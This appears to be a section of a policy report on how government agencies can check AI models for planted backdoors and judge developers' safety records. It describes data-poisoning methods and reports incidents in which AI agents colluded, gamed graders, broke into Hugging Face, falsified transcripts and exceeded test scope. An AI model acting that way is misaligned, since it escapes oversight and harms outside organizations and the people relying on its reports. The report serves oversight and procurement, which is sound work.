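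## Records of how a model was trained and from what it was built

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, but inspecting its training data doesn't change the data. Most planted behaviour also begins in the training data. To plant the backdoor in the Ohio example, an attacker would normally need examples that contain both the payment system's name and the faulty code. An auditor with the data can search for such examples directly, without guessing the trigger that would make the finished model misbehave.

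### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker outside the company can plant text in a model's training data, because developers collect much of that data from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the text, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption.

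Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They intended the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the 13-billion-weight models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones. For these largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that text would have had to plant about 155,000 documents. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Using a hundred times as many clean examples made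 little difference.

These backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether they would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The study is good evidence that a tiny amount of text can plant a crude backdoor early in training, but weaker evidence that a stranger with 250 web pages could control a commercial product. Getting the text into the training data seems feasible. The researchers cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training set.

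Spot checks would probably miss an attack this small. If a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens and 250 poisoned documents are still enough for the attack to work, about one document in 36 million would be poisoned. An auditor who read a million documents at random would have less than a 3% chance of finding a poisoned one. The auditor needs either software that reads every document or a record of where each one came from, which would let the auditor concentrate on sources that strangers can edit.

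### Searching the data for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger, whose black-box audits mostly failed to find a secret loyalty, had more success with the training data. They mixed their loyalty training set into ordinary conversations in three proportions and trained a model with 7 billion weights on each mixture. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the test conversations that met the condition for triggering it.

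They then took 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each one was as training data. The instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians. The table shows how many conversations got a 5.

| Poisoned share of the mixture | Poisoned conversations to expect among 100 | Rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
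| 12.5% | about 12 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The monitor probably succeeded where questioning had failed because the researchers had to write the behaviour out in full to teach it to the model. The training data contained many conversations in which an assistant encouraged an angry user to commit violence, and these look alarming even to a reader who has never heard of the politician. The finished model behaved this way only under its secret condition, which an auditor would have had to recreate to see the behaviour.

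In each mixture, two ordinary conversations also got a 5, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. False alarms matter more when poisoned conversations are rarer. If the monitor caught 40% of poisoned conversations, roughly as it did here, and searched a million conversations of which 0.1% were poisoned, it would flag 400 poisoned conversations and about 20,000 ordinary ones. About one in 51 flagged conversations would be poisoned. Reviewing them would be tedious, but a human reviewer would find poisoned conversations about 20 times as often as by reading at random, and one clear example is enough to start an investigation. The 40% and 2% rates are rough because they come from only 15 flagged conversations.

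A more careful attacker could use data that looks harmless. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that some poisoned data survived all 11 data-level defences tested, and it recommends auditing the finished model as well. A buyer also rarely has the data. The developer usually does, but a hostile developer would not report what it had planted.

### What a buyer can get now

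Buyers can get four kinds of record, though not for every model.

| Record | Who checks it | Would it reveal poisoning? |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's public summary of training content | The EU's AI Office can check that the developer filled in the form correctly | Almost certainly not |
| A list of the models, datasets and software in a product | Usually only the vendor, unless the contract lets the buyer check | No, but it helps a buyer trace a dataset that later turns out to be poisoned |
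| Signed weights | The buyer's software | Only if someone changed the weights after the developer signed them |
| The data and documentation of a fully open model | Anyone with enough time and computing power | Possibly, if somebody searches |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models on the EU market to publish a summary of their training data, even if the model is free and open. American agencies can read these summaries too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has developers list the large public datasets they used, the top 10% of websites by the amount of content collected, and the commercially available models that generated any of the training data. The form mainly serves copyright holders and people whose personal data a developer may have used. Developers report the total amount of text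 only as one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

This form is unlikely to expose a poisoner. If the 250 documents were on an obscure website, the site would probably not be in the top 10%. If they were on Wikipedia, the summary would list only "Wikipedia". The AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it does not check whether particular content went into a model.

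The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, through which an employee who knew of deliberate poisoning could give the office far more information than the form would.

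Many of the summaries are also vague. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) provides 242 questions for grading them on transparency and usefulness. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, got an A and an A+. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both.

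Developers' public summaries often leave out details that an auditor would need. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that most developers mentioned Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. None had listed the websites they crawled themselves. The grades measure only how well a developer filled in the form, so a hostile developer could earn an A+.

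A component list records what an AI product was built from, and two widely used software standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. In the Ohio example, the list would name the open-weight coding model and perhaps the datasets its developer had declared. It would not show that one of the datasets was poisoned, but if a researcher discovered this a year later, the agency could look up which of its products were affected instead of telephoning every vendor.

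Like the checksum described earlier, a signature on a model's weights confirms that nobody has changed the file. It also confirms who issued the file, because only the holder of the issuer's private key can produce the signature. Neither would have caught the backdoor in the Ohio example.

An outsider could repeat Lamerton and Roger's search only on a fully open model. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo models, has a tool that matches phrases in an answer to passages in the training data, which could help an official investigate a suspicious reply. But fully open models are generally weaker than the best commercial ones, so an agency that insisted on them would often have to accept worse answers.

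### Proving what data a model was trained on

A developer could publish clean data and train on something else, so a buyer needs evidence that the records match the model. That evidence is hard to get from the model alone, because tests of whether a language model was trained on a particular text often do little better than chance.

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed that developers keep a training log containing copies of the weights saved at regular intervals and the exact data used in between. An inspector picks some of the intervals, repeats the training and checks that the weights come out nearly the same. The check has to allow small differences because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and other researchers have used this allowance to forge logs. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud adapted the idea in 2023 to verify training data. One of their checks that needs less computation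 relies on a model fitting the data it has just seen better than data it saw earlier.

The cost depends on how much training the inspector repeats. Repeating 1% of a $200 million training run would cost about $2 million, and if the developer tampered with only one interval, the inspector would have a 1% chance of picking it. If the developer spread the tampering over 250 intervals, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%, but each change may then be small enough to pass as a rounding difference. The inspector also needs the developer's data and weights, which few companies would give to a customer.

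Cryptography could in principle let a vendor prove that a model was trained on a particular dataset without revealing either one. Abbaszadeh and colleagues described such a method in 2024. For an image model with 10 million weights, the proof took 15 minutes per training step, so 10,000 steps would take more than three months. Language models are often thousands of times larger.

Even a perfect proof of training would establish only that the model came from the stated data. An honest developer that had unknowingly collected 250 poisoned web pages could prove every step of its training and still sell a model with a backdoor. Proofs help catch a developer that lies about its data, but someone still has to search the data for poison.

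### Products built on another developer's model

A backdoor in a model's original weights can survive fine-tuning by another company, so a buyer also needs to know which model a product started from. Vendors don't always disclose this. In March 2026 Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, released Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5. The company confirmed this after a user spotted Kimi's name in a technical identifier. The House Homeland Security Committee later examined Anysphere's use of Chinese models.

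Using Kimi was not improper, and no evidence suggests that Composer 2 contains planted behaviour. But an official who asked only who owned the vendor would have learned that it was a company in San Francisco, not that its model was built on Kimi. Blankvoort and colleagues note that the EU summary for Bielik, a Polish model, does disclose that its developers fine-tuned it from a model by the French company Mistral. The EU form has a field for this, but a company that modifies a model must complete the form only if its changes are large enough to make it a provider in its own right.

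If a vendor doesn't disclose what its model was built from, tests can help show whether it derives from another model. They work best when the tester has both models' weights. Training starts from random numbers, so separately trained models should not share detailed patterns in their weights, whereas a fine-tuned copy keeps most of its parent's patterns. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues used this difference to test all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Such results can still be disputed. In July 2025, an anonymous group compared weights and claimed that a Huawei model came from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied.

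A tester of a hosted product can see only its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena showed in 2025 that a derived model agrees with its parent's answers more often than unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, their test found 80% to 90% of the derived ones, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derived. Since up to one in ten flagged models was not derived, a positive result justifies questioning the vendor but not excluding the product before the vendor has replied. None of the models tested had more than about 4 billion weights. The tester also has to guess the parent and have access to it, which is easy for Kimi or DeepSeek but harder for a model that nobody outside its developer can use.

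### Models trained on another model's answers

Distillation links two models more loosely, because the new model learns from the older one's answers without copying its weights. The practice is common and often legitimate. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and that academics often use distillation in research.

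On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of unauthorized distillation. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the other five were Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies allegedly spread their requests across different accounts and platforms. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Their advisory calls distillation itself legitimate and useful in research, as Intelligence Community News'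 *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes.

If the accusation is right, some models that US agencies avoid because they are Chinese learned part of their behaviour from models those agencies buy. The amount of data involved is small next to the trillions of tokens in a modern training set, but it may matter a lot in the later stages of training, which use far less data.

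Distillation, in which a new model learns from an older model's answers, is less likely than copying weights to pass on a backdoor. Unless the questions put to the older model happened to contain the trigger, its answers would usually give the new model nothing harmful to learn. A general slant could pass on more easily, because it may affect many ordinary answers. Distillation is also harder than copying to prove from outside, because two models may also give similar answers if both learned from the same web pages.

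### What "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could mean

The DHS order against DeepSeek requires civilian agencies to remove third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". This could describe very different products.

| Product | DeepSeek's part in it | How an agency could find out |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that runs DeepSeek's weights | The whole model | A component list or a test of ancestry |
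| Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 | Microsoft trained DeepSeek-R1 further | Microsoft says so |
| Some of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models | DeepSeek-R1 wrote part of the training data, but the weights came from Meta | Nvidia says so |
| A website | A programmer had DeepSeek write some of the code | Asking the contractor |
| A model trained with a method called GRPO | DeepSeek published the method in 2024 | The developer's technical report, if there is one |

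An "implementation" normally means a working version of something, so the first two products probably fall under the order. They also carry the most risk of planted behaviour, because they still contain DeepSeek's weights. Nvidia's models are harder to classify, because a literal reader could say that Nvidia developed them using DeepSeek, although DeepSeek influenced them only through text that Nvidia could inspect. Another programmer can review the website's code. GRPO is published mathematics that developers in many countries use, and banning it would remove a large part of the market without making anyone safer.

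The broadest reading would also penalise vendors for being open, since Microsoft and Nvidia disclosed what they did and a less open vendor might escape notice. DHS could avoid this by stating which kinds of use the order covers.

Agencies could ask vendors which model they started from and which models generated their training data. Both questions are already on the EU form. The White House memorandum on language models lets agencies ask whether any training took place abroad, but the answer could miss a foreign starting model, because a company can fine-tune Chinese weights entirely in Nevada. A test of the model's ancestry would have a fair chance of exposing a lie about the starting weights, but a lie about which models generated the training data would be much harder to catch.

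## The developer's safety practices and record

A model trained on clean data can still be misaligned, because it can learn bad behavior from the way its developer rewards it. If the developer scores a coding agent by how many tests its programs pass, the agent may learn to tamper with the tests. It helps a buyer to know whether the developer looks for such behavior, reports it and acts on what it finds. The buyer cannot judge this risk by asking who might want to cause it, because nobody plans it.

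Suppose training leaves 20 of every 100 new models with a serious fault. A developer that finds and fixes 15 of them will release 5 faulty models, while one that never checks will release all 20. Good practices are also evidence about future versions, which matters to an agency whose hosted model may change every few months. They are weaker evidence against a backdoor, since a hostile developer could run an excellent safety team and hide the backdoor from it.

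### What developers must publish

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish some of this evidence. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

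In the EU, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing a "systemic risk".

| Document | Who sees it under SB 53 | Who sees it under the EU code |
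|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public, apart from redactions | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only where the risks call for one |
| Report on a new model | The public, by the time of release | The AI Office; again, the public gets a summary only where the risks call for one |
| Report of a serious incident | California's emergency services office, normally within 15 days | The AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |

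An agency in Oregon can read a developer's framework but not its incident reports. From 2027 the California office will publish an anonymized annual summary of these reports. An agency could ask bidders for copies of what they have already sent to the AI Office, which would take them little effort to provide.

SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gave 10,000 claimants the wrong deadline would fall far short of that threshold. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a company with billions in revenue probably worries more about its reputation than about the fine.

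Developers write their own safety frameworks and can change them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several criticisms of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin. One is that the third version of the company's safety policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not show that the risks were acceptable. Calvin also objects that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but a buyer with a five-year contract should not assume that this year's framework will still apply in the contract's final year.

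### Scores for transparency and safety

Two indexes try to make developers comparable. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, gave 13 companies a point for each of 100 indicators they met, such as saying where their training data came from. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly included companies. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models.

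The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for tighter limits on AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+ and Google DeepMind got C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek got D, and Alibaba got D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable AI.

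The transparency index is easier to check than the safety grades, because anyone can look up whether a company has published a particular fact. But a company could earn a point for disclosing that it hardly tests its models. The safety grades take quality into account, though they depend on the experts' opinions. In 2026 the two companies with the best grades both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. The grades may not predict such incidents well, or companies with better practices may find and publish more of them.

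### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has several times examined AI companies from the inside, which neither index does. Its October 2026 review of Anthropic is the most useful example for a buyer.

In August Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out. The case for "low" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has several layers:

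- the models probably do not have strong "covert capabilities", which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed;
- the misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little harm;
- severe misalignment that it does not know about is very unlikely to be pervasive, and would do little expected harm if it appeared only in certain contexts;
- if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent it in most of the cases considered.

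Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based the review solely on the internal version of the report, including passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion during the publication process.

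The METR evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of 15 July, but their reason was less reassuring than Anthropic's. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to the safeguards or Anthropic's alignment training. They also doubted that the methods in Anthropic's report would reliably have detected a higher risk.

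The reason for a low risk rating matters because capabilities keep improving. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having harmful aims, a 1% chance of being able to carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. If these are independent, the overall risk is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to carry out the plan and the other probabilities stay the same, the risk rises to 5%. An agency should not apply a "low risk" rating from a report on July's models to next year's models.

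The reviewers first questioned Anthropic's benchmark for covert capabilities. It was a poor guide to whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring because it left out some methods, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models later used such methods in real incidents. Some of those incidents also fitted a category of hidden misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which weakened its argument about the whole category.

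The withheld passages, which included examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded, also changed the reviewers' view. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two ways a model might sabotage safety research posed a greater risk. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items. Even a buyer who had carefully read the whole public report would have come away with too favourable an impression.

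The review also recommended that testers attack the monitoring system from end to end, looking for ways through it, and that Anthropic add to its list the risk that AI might undermine the company's own decisions about safety. A government could ask any developer whether it has taken these steps.

An agency should note that Anthropic's "low" rating is for the risk of catastrophe. A model could be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still mark unread complaints as resolved. Anthropic also claims in the report that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. That section is the closest the report comes to covering planted behaviour, but it is less than a page long.

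### What more access changed

METR's other reviews followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report.

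An earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), assessed the risk that the same model might sabotage Anthropic's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR found most of that evidence clearly presented.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬, six people got company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged material, and they usually cannot see the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can demand the removal of information in certain categories and has the final say on what belongs in them. METR may still say publicly how much access it had.

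Greater access led METR to a less reassuring conclusion. Its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describes the redactions that were important to those conclusions. A buyer therefore has to trust METR's judgment, which is still better than trusting only Anthropic's.

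### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident can show how well a developer's practices work under pressure. In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Some tasks turned out to be impossible.

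METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how agents that were supposed to be isolated then discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that a grader would read their transcripts to see how they had got the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it, although OpenAI had apparently never set up such a check.

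On 11 July the effort grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the grading worked, although OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder. The difference matters to a buyer because agents that study how people check their work may learn to defeat other checks besides the one test that stolen answers would defeat.

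The agents also researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. Agencies and developers rely on such transcripts to find out what an agent has done. An agency could also set an impossible task by accident, for instance by telling an agent to reconcile two land registers that contradict each other.

The investigation had limits. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with over 100 in the private one. But it invited the researchers back twice and gave them more complete data after they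 pointed out gaps.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat, earlier incidents in training, or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. A government customer would particularly want to know the plans, since GPT-5.6 is available to agencies too. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. This suggests the company took the problem seriously, but outsiders would need to see the new systems to judge whether they work.

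California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The allegation is unproven, but if the case goes ahead, it may reveal internal documents that no voluntary review could have obtained.

### Anthropic's incidents

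On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, the company found a fourth case in a set that its search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing for the review had improved Anthropic's own search before METR published anything about it.

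Anthropic's explanations of the incidents have varied. According to Mowshowitz, it told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as a result of the configuration mistake rather than a sign of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in system cards, so a customer who read the cards closely would have had some warning.

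In another case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, so a configuration mistake cannot explain what the model did. In nine of 43 runs (21%), it took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). The incident is good evidence that the misalignment was real, although the rate does not predict how often the model would do this in office work, because the usual safeguards against hacking were off and the task was to break into a simulated network.

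### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees often know about problems their company has not published. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

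The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider cannot tell who is right, and both accounts may be partly true. A company has to protect sensitive information, but firing people over contact with an evaluator can frighten their colleagues, whatever the reason. Suppose five employees know about a fault and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. If they decide independently, the evaluator has a 41% chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each employee's chance to 2%, the evaluator's chance falls to about 10%, and a clean report becomes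 much weaker evidence.

SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers within the company. METR is an outside evaluator, so reports to it fall into neither category, and a buyer may want to know whether a developer's confidentiality rules let its staff speak freely to evaluators.

### Whether disclosure should count against a vendor

An official who simply counts published incidents will favour developers that look less or say less. The figures below are invented.

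| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 10 | 40 |
| Share that the developer finds | 80% | 25% |
| Share of those that it publishes | 100% | 10% |
| Incidents that the buyer hears about | 8 | 1 |

A developer can look eight times safer than a competitor despite having had four times as many incidents, if it discloses a much smaller share of them. Something like this may already have happened. In May 2026, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, at one point posing as an administrator. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public around the beginning of September. A government comparing vendors' public records that summer would have missed the incident.

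Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, picks out several alarming facts that Anthropic disclosed without having to. One was that it had run unrestricted, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A buyer can reasonably count the lapse against Anthropic's practices while crediting its honesty in admitting it.

A lack of reported incidents is informative only if the developer has searched for them. Anthropic says it searched 481 million transcripts and found no further serious cases. This is some evidence that there were few to find, although Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to review the suspicious transcripts. A developer that has never described a search has given the buyer no such evidence.

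Customers influence what developers choose to disclose. METR acknowledges that while drafting its Hugging Face report, it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its decisions. An agency that rejected every bidder with a published incident would discourage them far more. The agency could instead ask all bidders how many transcripts they had searched, what they had found and who outside the company had checked. If the contract treated concealing an incident as a breach, Developer B would have a reason to disclose it.

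### Proposals for stronger checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes grading outside audits by how much assurance they provide. Its four levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. It suggests the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers, and the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A common scale would let an agency specify a level in a tender, much as it can ask for a class of FedRAMP certificate. METR's October review would presumably rank low, because it relied on a single report written by the company under review.

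In its June progress report, METR (2026) argues for assessing whole companies at regular intervals instead of checking single models at release. The ExploitGym agents are a good argument for this, since some ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of such an assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR also wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation.

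These arrangements are mostly voluntary. Developers that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but Anthropic still decides what its evaluators may see. Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

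| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways |

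None of these was law in early December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If one passes, the benefit to buyers will depend on how much the regulator shares. An agency would learn from an approval only that a model had met the required standard, whereas the full results might show which of two approved models better suited its work.

### Cost, secrecy and capture

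Thorough checks are expensive. METR estimates that its short investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. A $5 million audit would be trivial for a developer with $50 billion in revenue but would take a quarter of the revenue of one with $20 million. Mandatory audits could therefore protect the largest companies from competition. SB 53 limits this problem by reserving its main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, but a smaller developer can also train a dangerous model. Agencies can reduce the burden by letting a single audit of a developer cover all the vendors that build on its models.

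Developers have reason to keep some details of their safeguards secret, because disclosing them would help attackers or competitors. But a developer can also use these reasons to hide something embarrassing. METR's right to say that a redaction affected its conclusions is a sensible compromise, because a buyer at least learns that something important is missing. Government evaluators with security clearances could see more, but other countries' governments would still depend on what those evaluators chose to publish.

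The last worry is capture, meaning that evaluators come to see things as the company does. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

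METR takes no payment from companies for work such as the Hugging Face investigation, and its reviews contain plenty of criticism that Anthropic could have vetoed. Yet METR has agreed with the company's overall rating in all three of the 2026 reviews that assessed catastrophic risk in these reports. The ratings may have been right, but a reader cannot rule out that friendly evaluators find it easier to criticize the evidence than the conclusion. Paid evaluators raise a similar doubt. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially, but 春夏冬 reports that the company is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations, because no pooled or government fund exists yet.

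Government evaluators would not need the company's money or permission, but their superiors may want a particular answer, as the White House did when it pressed GSA to list Grok. A buyer would have more reason to trust a favourable result if evaluators with different funders had reached it independently.
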